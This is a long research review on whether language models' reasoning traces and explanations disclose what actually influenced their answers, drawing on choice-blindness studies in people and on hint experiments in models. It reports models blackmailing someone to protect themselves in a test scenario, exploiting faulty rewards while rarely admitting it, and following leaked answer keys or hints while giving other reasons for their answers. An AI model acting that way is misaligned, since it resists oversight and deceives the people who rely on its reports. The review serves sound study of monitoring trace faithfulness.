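Developers train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if a response they had rejected was presented as their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response.

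The 50 annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 annotators never objected. Language models then sorted the justifications by which response each described, and a manual check followed.

| What the annotator wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fits the original choice | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
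| A reason that fits the swapped response | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| A generic reason that could fit either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

People are clearly justifying a choice they didn't make only when their reasons fit the swapped response. For example, one annotator had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to Venus. The response swapped in for it said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The annotator praised this response as "specific and accurate".

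The figure of 91% undetected swaps should therefore be interpreted with caution. Wu takes the reasons that fit the original choice as a sign of implicit memory, meaning that people remembered their choice without realising that the page showed a different one. A simpler possibility is that they didn't read the page closely and wrote down what they remembered, in which case their justifications may have been accurate. Nine people who never objected also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, like the silent participants in the photograph experiment.

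When an annotator misses a swap on the justification page, the choice they already recorded doesn't change. Wu sees the missed swap as a sign that preferences are unstable. In a separate test of how much bad labels matter, Wu swapped labels at random in a training set. The gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model, and 33% for another. The usual accuracy measure barely reflected this damage, falling by less than one percentage point for the smaller model with 10% of labels wrong. The experiment measured the effect of wrong labels, but not how often choice blindness produces them.

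### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, chose the better one in each and justified its choice. The experimenter then replied along the lines of "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation.

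Nine of the models almost always corrected the experimenter, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When models did accept it, they could justify the choice as fluently as any human participant. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 picked Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant".

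A model can correct the experimenter without remembering its choice, because it can reread its first answer. A participant in the face experiment could likewise catch every swap by checking a written note of each choice. To see how much the models relied on their earlier justifications, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the letter of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. This was an extreme result, as acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models caught nearly every false claim with or without the justification.

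Wu concludes that some models had only been matching text, while others reread the two responses. The first claim is plausible, but text matching alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so badly, because the letter was still in the conversation and was all the text the model needed to catch the false claim. A paragraph criticising Response A may be harder to overlook or contradict than a single letter. The models that kept catching the error may have checked the letter or judged the responses afresh, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

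Models were also more likely to accept the false claim when their original preference was weak, just as people object less when they are unsure of their choice. But Wu counted a preference as weak if the model disagreed with the human annotator's label in the dataset, which doesn't measure how sure the model was. A model can firmly prefer a response that an annotator rejected. The result might mean that models accept the false claim when they are unsure, or that they accept it when the experimenter names the response the annotator preferred.

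Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter acknowledged the model's real choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. This condition doesn't test choice blindness, because the experimenter made no false claim about the model's choice. But it makes the version without pressure harder to interpret, because a model that accepts the false claim "you preferred Response A" may also be deferring to the user. The text alone can't show whether the model has lost track of its choice or is knowingly going along with the claim, and the same uncertainty applies to the human participants who said nothing.

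The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning traces, because Wu removed the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, leaving only the justifications the models had written for the user.

### Whether models recognise their own answers

An experiment closer to the human ones would take away the model's written record of its choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, while studying how models respond to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see the first one, but in only 13.1% when it could. Three other models,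 including GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also less likely to change answers they could see. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

The bias depended on what the prompt said about where the answer came from. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer was another model's, seeing it no longer made a difference: Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it wasn't. The answer was really Gemma's own in both versions of the experiment. So Gemma seems to have relied on the description in the prompt, not on any recognition of its own work. (The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma a reason to trust the answer less.)

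Kumaran and colleagues also ran something close to a choice swap. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed it its real answer. It could have done this by checking the numbers again, without knowing what it had said before. Checking again would not expose a swapped preference between two faces, since either answer could be genuine. Models may therefore be good at catching swaps on questions with clear answers even if they can't access their earlier choice.

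In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", whenever one of 19 open-weight models wrote it, and the model continued from the altered text. Models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. When they explained the odd word, they usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. For example, after "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!"

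That apology is false, but an outsider reading the same transcript might also guess that the writer had slipped. Cetoli also found that the words after each swap became harder for all 19 models to predict, and interprets this as a sign that the models register the swap internally even when they don't mention it. But nonsense in a text should make the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote it. Showing that a model had registered interference with its *own* output would require comparing this effect with that of the same odd word in somebody else's text.

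The benchmark has other limits. It included no frontier models, used default settings that may have left reasoning off in some models, and kept replacing "the" even while models tried to comment on the problem. It also altered answers rather than reasoning traces. Cetoli reports that Cywiński and colleagues (2025) and Napa and colleagues (2026) altered traces, then asked models whether anyone had changed them, and found modest detection rates.

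### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

Swap experiments show that people and models can convincingly justify a choice without drawing on whatever caused it. Raters could hardly tell people's explanations for swapped faces from their explanations for faces they had actually chosen, so a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence that its author knows why they chose. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting must be demonstrated.

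The swaps can't establish that, because two explanations can read alike even if one comes from memory and the other from looking at the photograph in hand. A swap breaks the usual link between a person's choice and the option in front of them, so they may rely more than usual on what they can see. Even with a swap, about a third of the annotators' justifications fitted the response they had originally chosen. People can do considerably better without one, as Morris and colleagues found with rental homes.

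The inference is even weaker for models' reasoning traces, because a trace comes before the answer and may have helped produce it, whereas a justification of a swapped choice comes after the choice and can't have caused it.

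## What the human findings predict for different kinds of task

Experiments on people can suggest where to look for omissions in models' reasoning traces, but they can't establish what models do. One popular view conflates two separate distinctions by holding that models tend to justify their answers after the fact on easy judgment tasks but have to write a faithful trace on demanding tasks.

### Hard tasks and serial tasks

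A task is hard for a model if the model tends to do it badly, especially when it has to answer at once. A task is serial if each step needs the result of the step before, whereas a judgment task calls for an overall evaluation or comparison. Both kinds can be easy or hard:

| | Judgment task | Serial task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Saying which of two short reviews is friendlier | Adding 5 and 7, then doubling the result |
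| Hard | Grading an essay, or choosing a hire from several strong applicants | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers |

The popular view is based on comparing easy judgments with hard serial tasks. Even if traces were much more faithful for the multiplication than for the reviews, nobody could tell whether that was because the multiplication was hard or because it was serial. The comparison also leaves out hard judgments, where a hidden influence could lead to someone losing a job.

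The product of two ten-digit numbers has 19 or 20 digits, so a guess will practically never be right. A model that can't find the product in one step has to write down partial results. But a model can give an essay a grade from 1 to 10 immediately, even if the essay is hard to grade well. The difficulty makes the grade less reliable, but the model still doesn't have to write its reasons in the trace.

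Hard judgments can include serial steps. Suppose a model marks an essay out of 5 on each of argument, evidence, structure and style, gives it 4, 3, 4 and 3, and adds the marks to get 14. The student's name may have raised the mark for argument from 3 to 4. The trace would still show every mark and a correct sum, even if it left out the effect of the name.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) defends a narrower version of the popular view. It argues that as a task gets harder for the model, the trace goes from merely accompanying the answer to constraining it. The paper leaves aside whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation. So even if the claim is right, the answer to a hard task could depend on a trace that omits an important influence.

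### Seven predictions

The human research suggests seven predictions about models, each of which an experiment could contradict.

1. Quick judgments with a background influence produce the most omissions. Shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings never gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argue that a question about an object draws attention to the object and away from its surroundings. A model that has to say which of two summaries is better should likewise write about the summaries, and not about which one came first. The prediction fails if traces disclose background influences as often in quick judgments as in other tasks. Omission rates alone can't settle this, because quick judgments might produce more omissions just by being easier to sway.

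2. Serial tasks that are too long to do without writing put their steps in the trace. People can report the intermediate products of 17 × 45, and a model has to keep such results in its text. What counts as too long will vary between models and may change with training. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) offers a workable threshold. It counts a trace as necessary if the model could not have given the answer without one, and requires tasks on which the model does so less than 1% of the time. If a model solved such tasks and its traces didn't contain the steps, the prediction would be wrong.

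3. Even in long serial tasks, the trace may not say what set the goal, the first guess or the stopping point. People often can't report how they recognised something, and chess grandmasters thinking aloud tended to leave out whatever had led them straight to a move. Imagine a model working out the tax of someone who has mentioned hoping for a refund. If the first result is a refund, the model stops. If it is a bill, the model checks again and finds another deduction. Every line of arithmetic may be correct, yet the trace never explains why only one of the results needed checking. Evidence against this prediction would be traces that disclosed such influences as reliably as they showed the arithmetic.

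4. Weak preferences are the easiest to justify either way. People missed more reversals of their moral opinions when they held those opinions weakly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a related experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues. Misleading feedback about a choice had more influence on people's reports when their internal evidence was weak, and people could be very confident in reports that were wrong. An experimenter can measure the strength of a model's preference by repeating the question. Choosing A in 55 runs out of 100 indicates a weak preference, and choosing it in 95 a strong one. The prediction would be in trouble if models defended a swapped choice just as often when their preference was strong.

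5. Models register embarrassing or forbidden causes but don't report them. Some people who said nothing about a swapped photograph had noticed the swap. Writing may add to the problem: Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test by Silveira in which people gave noticeably different responses in writing than aloud, and in which writing went along with more self-censorship. To test the prediction, an experimenter could give a model the same answer either in a teacher's note or in a leaked answer key. If both had the same influence and traces disclosed the leaked key just as often, that would count against it. A lower disclosure rate for the key would fit the prediction, but the experimenter would still need separate evidence that the model had registered the key as an influence.

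6. Models accurately report how they weighed attributes listed in the prompt. People did this well for rental homes. In the study by Morris and colleagues, choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as observers' reports did, and five times as much for films. Other studies give less reason for optimism, as *Parental rights or parental wrongs* puts the usual correlation between weights measured in different ways, such as from reports and from choices, at 0.40 to 0.70. A weak correlation in models would count against the prediction. A strong one would support it, but wouldn't be evidence of introspective access if another model could infer the weights equally well from the choices. Nor would it be if the model were repeating a standard rule, as Nisbett and Wilson suspect stockbrokers do when they describe how they assess shares.

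7. Tasks beyond the model's ability produce a guess with a justification. People facing Wason and Evans's card problem seem to have picked the cards that the rule mentioned and then argued for them. The prediction applies mainly to tasks that make guessing easy, such as multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer isn't enough to confirm it, because a model may also work through a problem and make a mistake halfway. If changing the steps in the trace regularly changed the answer, the model was probably using them, which would count against the prediction. So would traces that openly called the answer a guess.

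If these predictions are right, traces won't steadily become more informative as tasks get harder. A model may not need its trace for a short sum, but it does for a long one. On a problem far beyond its ability, though, writing more may only produce a longer justification.

### Where the analogy may fail

Most of the people in these studies explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its trace before giving its answer. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people's reports made during a decision contained more material, and revealed more about the steps involved, than reports made afterwards. Studies of after-the-fact explanation may therefore make traces look less informative than they are. But if a model settles on an answer before it starts writing, its trace may be much like an after-the-fact explanation.

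Thinking aloud is the closest human equivalent of a trace, but speaking can interfere with a task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three three-digit numbers, but raised it by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles. Each accuracy figure came from only six students. The later meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best found almost no effect on average, though gains on some tasks and losses on others could produce that result.

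The students had to hold partial sums in memory while they talked, which may explain why they did worse at addition. A model can write its partial sums down instead. People tend to say less under heavy strain, but a model should need to write more for a longer calculation, so applying the human finding directly to models would give the wrong prediction.

Models also learn from human explanations, including confabulated ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training data contains demonstrations of introspection, so a model may make claims about its mental states without examining them. A model that has read thousands of clothing reviews will have seen many that praise the fabric and hardly any that credit the garment's position on the table. It could omit position just by imitating how people explain their choices. The first prediction would then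 come true without being evidence that the model and the shoppers omitted position for the same reason. A model that has read about the stocking experiment might instead mention position when a shopper wouldn't.

Models have a large advantage over people as experimental subjects because a researcher can rerun them with a single factor changed. A shopper can't forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs in a different order, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people. A researcher can measure a factor's effect on one model's answer to one question by running the model repeatedly with and without that factor. The researcher can also edit the trace and let the model continue from there, which has no real equivalent in people.

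### Whether to use human introspection as a guide at all

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a "lightweight" concept of introspection can apply to models, and says the inner monologues of reasoning models resemble what people report when they reflect on their own thoughts. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of introspection, since models learn to write from human text.

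A better argument for the comparison starts from what information the explaining part of a system can access. Barez and colleagues compare reasoning traces to the explanations of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Šekrst and Geld recount the best-known case, which Gazzaniga and LeDoux described. The patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw, while the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had access to the claw and the shovel but not the snow, and it produced a reason that fitted the information it had.

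Any system might make this kind of mistake if the part that explains a choice can't access what caused it. It is unclear whether models are built that way. The same network produces a model's trace and its answer, and that network hasn't been divided as a split-brain patient's brain has. Barez and colleagues call the comparison speculative and warn against attributing human-like thinking to models.

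Human research may be more useful for its methods than for its conclusions. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers could detect false reports in the choice-blindness experiments only because they had a separate record of the original choice. Tests of reasoning traces likewise need evidence from outside the trace of what influenced the answer. Researchers can also adapt the comparison with observers by using a second model as the observer.

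The strongest reason for caution is that the research on people is an unreliable guide even to people. In the rental-home study, decision scientists underestimated people's accuracy, and senior faculty members' forecasts were the furthest off. Applying this research to models adds another step that could go wrong.

The seven predictions rely to different degrees on the analogy between models and people. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so we should expect written steps in a long serial task regardless of how people behave. The predictions about background influences, weak preferences and forbidden causes depend much more on models resembling the people whose explanations they learned from.

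## Which planted hints models mention and which they leave out

Most experiments on omissions in reasoning traces plant a hint, because the researcher then controls at least one thing that could have changed the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
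4. Check whether the traces in those cases credit the hint.

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question but switches to B when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. If the model works through the chemistry in its new trace without mentioning the professor, the case counts as an omission.

Hints that point to a wrong option give clearer evidence of influence, because models often correct their own mistakes without any hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong at first, then answered 16 of those correctly on the second try. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, all 16 could have been mistaken for hidden influence from the hint. A model is less likely to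 switch by chance to one particular wrong option, though this can happen when it finds two options almost equally likely.

Testing only hints that point to wrong options may also overstate how often models mention hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some helpful hints may have gone unmentioned because the model could solve those puzzles without the hint. A misleading hint also tends to conflict with the model's own working, which gives the model a reason to mention it.

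### The first hint experiments

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing cues to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The cues included a user's remark suggesting an answer and a pattern in the position of the correct answers in the worked examples before the question. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the traces rarely mentioned them.

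Later work suggests that the subtler the cue, the less often traces mention it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) sorted such cues into three levels. Easy cues used cultural references or framing, medium cues marked the correct answer in each worked example, and difficult cues always put the correct answer first. Models mentioned the easy cues most and the difficult ones least. Reasoning models did better than other models on the first two levels, but they also struggled to report that the correct answer had always come first. Position also influenced people in the stocking study, and none of them reported it.

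Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. They used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's or user's opinion (sycophancy)
- a claim that the model had already chosen the option (consistency)
- a visual pattern that picked out the option
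- metadata with the answer in a tag
- a piece of grading code that accepted only the hinted option
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether further reinforcement learning would make models disclose hints more often. The training rewarded correct final answers and did not directly reward or penalize what the trace said. Disclosure improved modestly, then levelled off. In another experiment, a faulty reward let models score well by exploiting a hint. Models learned to exploit the hints but typically mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their traces. This training did not reward mentioning the hint, so a model could learn the exploit without learning to report it.

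### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the design with twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. Young classified the traces in two ways. The stricter method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The more lenient method accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

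| Hint | What the prompt adds | Answers switched | Disclosure, strict judge | Disclosure, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The answer, taken from the answer key without permission | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Grader | The option that an automated grader expects | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Metadata | The answer in a tag | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Professor (sycophancy) | The opinion of a Stanford expert | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
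| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option before | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The switching rates here are Young's counts divided by the 5,976 runs per hint, with no correction for chance. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the target option to first place. That hint switched only 186 answers, and it added no text to the prompt, so the judges had no wording to look for.

According to the strict judge, models disclosed the consistency and professor hints least. Young had expected them to disclose the metadata and grader hints least, because those are less overt. Young tentatively suggests that admitting they deferred to an expert or to their own earlier answer conflicts with models' training to reason independently, while other training encourages them to flag anything unethical. The experiment tested neither part of this explanation.

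How often a hint leads to an omission depends on how often it changes the answer, as well as how often the model discloses it. The consistency hint had a low disclosure rate but rarely changed answers, so it had an undisclosed influence in only 7% of runs. The professor hint changed three times as many answers and led to omissions in 16% of runs, the highest rate of the five hints. The grader and unauthorised-access hints had high disclosure rates, but they changed so many answers that each still led to omissions in about 11% of runs.

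Disclosure rates, as measured by the strict judge, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation: QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Rates also varied by hint type within the same model. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 96.4% of the grader hints that had influenced it but only 24.2% of the professor hints.

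### Noticing a hint and saying so

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint and searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words associated with that hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
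| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme model was GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI. Hint words appeared in 93% of its traces and in none of its visible answers.

These figures help separate two reasons a model might not mention a factor: it never registered the factor, or it registered it and didn't say so. If a model writes about the professor in its trace but leaves the professor out of its answer, it must have registered the professor. Researchers studying choice blindness had to measure people's pupils to get comparable evidence. In the 11.8% of cases where hint words appear in neither text, either explanation is still possible, and the model may also have referred to the hint in other words.

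A model can leave a hint out of its answer without trying to conceal it. GPT-OSS-120B's visible answer was often just a letter, including in nearly all the cases where it had followed the grader hint. The prompt had told models to select exactly one option, and a one-letter answer has no room for a reason. Young describes the gap as suppression and compares it to models behaving differently when they think nobody is watching. A simpler explanation for the one-letter answers is that the model was following the requested format.

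Longer answers provide better evidence. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained an argument for option B. Its visible answer defended the hinted option, D, by explaining that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the trace. Like the people who praised a face they had rejected, the model gave a reason that fitted the option in front of it. Young also found a trace in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not say option D was false, "to avoid confusion". These examples come from a reading of about 60 cases, so they show that models do this but not how often.

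The word search probably exaggerates the gap. Its list for the consistency hint included "consistent", so a long chemistry trace describing a result as "consistent with" a theory would count as acknowledging the hint. "Source" and "evaluation", which were on other lists, could cause the same mistake. In visible answers, the search could also miss real acknowledgements. Step-3.5-Flash justified one answer by citing "the provided answer key", which openly names the source but contains none of the words listed for the unauthorised-access hint.

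### Why the disclosure rates disagree

Chen and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%, while Young's was 74.8% with the strict judge and 94.8% with the lenient method. Young tested no Claude models, which can explain why the two studies' averages differ, but not why their results for R1 do. Young notes that the company serving R1 may have updated it since the earlier study. The hints also differed. In Young's study, the professor was described as an expert in the subject, the grader hint was in plain English instead of code, and the unauthorised-access hint included an instruction to use the information. More explicit hints may be easier for models to notice and mention.

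In a test reported by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 60% of sycophancy hints and none of the hints that revealed the grading code. But METR found that the way a prompt presents a hint can matter a great deal. When METR changed how the prompt presented the metadata and grading-code hints, the disclosure rates changed too. According to the strict judge, the models Young tested disclosed the grader hint more often than the professor's opinion, which is the opposite of the order Anthropic reported. A ranking of hint types from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

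Chen and colleagues adjusted for answers that would have switched by chance and Young didn't, but this doesn't explain the difference between their R1 figures. The adjustment usually raises the disclosure rate, so without it Chen and colleagues' figure would probably have been even lower.

The choice of judge makes a large difference to the measured disclosure rate. On the same 10,276 cases, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, got an overall rate of 69.7% with the strict judge and 82.6% with the lenient method. The two differed most on the professor hint, where 883 of 2,034 cases counted as disclosure only under the lenient method and 2 only under the strict judge. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it "also" arrives at B. The lenient method counts this mention as disclosure,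 but the strict judge doesn't because the trace presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

Young considers both readings defensible. On the lenient count, nearly every trace would alert a reader to the professor's opinion, but on the strict count only about half would show that it affected the answer. The strict reading is closer to disclosure as defined here. The model chose another option when the professor wasn't mentioned, so a trace that presents B as an independent conclusion is misleading about why the answer changed.

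The claim that models disclose sycophancy least therefore depends on the judge. By the lenient count, the professor hint was the most disclosed of the five. The consistency hint ranked second lowest under one method and lowest under the other. Model rankings also vary with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the lenient method and seventh under the strict judge.

Neither method has been checked against human labels, and the strict judge can also count ambiguous wording as a mention of a hint. In one type of trace, the model chose D because it seemed "most consistent with the expected format". The judge counted this as a reference to the metadata hint, though the phrase may not refer to it.

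### Whether a trace has to name the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argued in December 2025 that a trace that omits the hint may be merely incomplete, but they didn't dispute that models leave hints out. In their replication with three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint when the model had switched its answer. For metadata and visual markers, nearly all of them left it out. They then asked whether those traces had affected the answer.

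One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and had the model answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% for one model. Another test trained the model to forget one step of its trace at a time. For one small Llama model, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it. Together with the mediation results, this is good evidence that a trace can help produce the hinted answer without naming the hint.

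However, both tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace, while the hint experiments measure whether the trace mentions the hint. The trace about the chair suppliers would pass a test of dependence but fail a test of disclosure.

Zaman and Srivastava's sampling results address disclosure more directly. Because one small model nearly always mentioned the professor at least once in 16 tries, they infer that its omissions came from limited space. But if a model mentions a hint in only 15% of its traces, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries is

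$$1 - 0.85^{16} \approx 0.93$$

So a model can reach a figure near 90% even if it leaves the hint out of most traces. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should increase in the same way for every hint, but the small models hardly improved on metadata and visual markers. However, the same formula gives a nearly flat line if the chance of a mention is close to zero. A person monitoring a model normally reads one trace per answer, so the rate per trace is the relevant measure.

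The researchers also looked for signs of the hint inside the models, using the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate computations into the words they would make most likely. In traces that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor", those words still appeared internally, especially near "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Some models were evidently still processing the hint while writing traces that left it out, which is evidence that they had not failed to register it. However, a model can carry information about a hint without representing that the hint is changing its answer.

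Zaman and Srivastava used an automated judge to identify traces that mentioned the hint, but it performed poorly. Only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They therefore repeated their tests of dependence using only traces with no hint words, and their conclusions held.

METR also thinks that requiring a trace to name the hint sets the bar too high for many purposes. It proposes a relaxed standard, which a trace meets if it either acknowledges the hint or shows every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. The trace gives a false source for the numbers, but it shows the calculation, so it passes. For a simple hint such as a professor's opinion, METR sees little reason to expect any mention, because the model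 can use the hint without writing anything down. (Hints that need computation are a different matter.)

Traces can also name a cause that had little effect, a problem hint tests aren't designed to catch. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The traces included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When they removed these lines and resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace, the models' decisions barely changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. This resembles the case of the students who blamed a power saw for their ratings of a film, but the parallel is imperfect because removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the threat from the prompt, so the motive could still have influenced the decisions.

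Despite these objections, the finding still holds that hints change answers and many of the traces omit this influence. The objections do undermine a further inference people often draw, that a trace which leaves out the hint must be a story written after the model had settled on its answer.

### Embarrassing and forbidden causes

The fifth prediction was that models register embarrassing or forbidden causes of their decisions but don't report them. So far, the evidence supports this more strongly for what models tell users than for what they write in their reasoning traces.

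Young's professor and unauthorised-access hints nearly provide the comparison needed to test the prediction, because they attribute the same wrong option to a respectable source and to an illicit one. Whether the traces fit the prediction depends on how disclosure is judged. The lenient method found less disclosure of the illicit source than of the professor (88.4% against 97.3%), as predicted, but the strict judge found more (79.4% against 53.9%). By either measure, models openly discussed the illicit hint in most of the traces it had influenced. They may not have seen this as admitting wrongdoing, since the prompt had told them to use the information.

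The difference is clearer in visible answers, where models used words associated with the hint in about 59% of answers that followed the professor hint and roughly 20% of those that followed the unauthorised-access hint. Some of that gap must come from the word lists, which missed answers that credited "the answer key" without calling it stolen or leaked.

Chen and colleagues' result for faulty rewards also fits the prediction, since a model might have learned not to admit exploiting a flaw in the scoring. But a model might also stop mentioning a heavily trained habit because it no longer needs to write anything to carry it out, much as practised people lose the intermediate steps they could once report. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train a model just as heavily to follow an innocent cue and see whether it disclosed that cue.

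In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared shameful motives with respectable ones. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought at the start of the trace that gave a reason to leave out an obvious name. The extreme version said to avoid Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. The plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Without a planted thought, the models included the expected name more than 99% of the time. With one, they included it 7% to 44% of the time. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

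| Model | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

All three models admitted the respectable reason far more often than the extreme one. When the planted reason was the extreme one, they offered other explanations, such as wanting a diverse range of fields. The respectable reason was no better at keeping the name off the list, so a stronger effect on the answer can't explain the difference. But besides being more shameful, the extreme reason was a rant in capital letters, unlike anything these models normally write, and a model might dismiss it as a glitch rather than hide it as a motive. Hao and colleagues also questioned the models only after the reason had been planted in the trace, so their results can't show whether a model with a shameful motive of its own would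 have written it there.

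## Unmentioned biases in everyday judgments

In the hint experiments, researchers chose in advance what would sway the model. Models also have biases that nobody planted, and researchers don't know beforehand which ones to look for in the trace. They can find these biases by giving a model two versions of a question that should get consistent answers, then comparing the answers.

### Saying yes to opposite questions

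Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. The 4,834 pairs covered mostly fairly obscure facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the positions of towns. Only one question in each pair should get a yes, but models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, with a plausible trace each time.

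A model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, so an inconsistent pair isn't enough to establish a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same kind, such as "Is this book longer than that one?", the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
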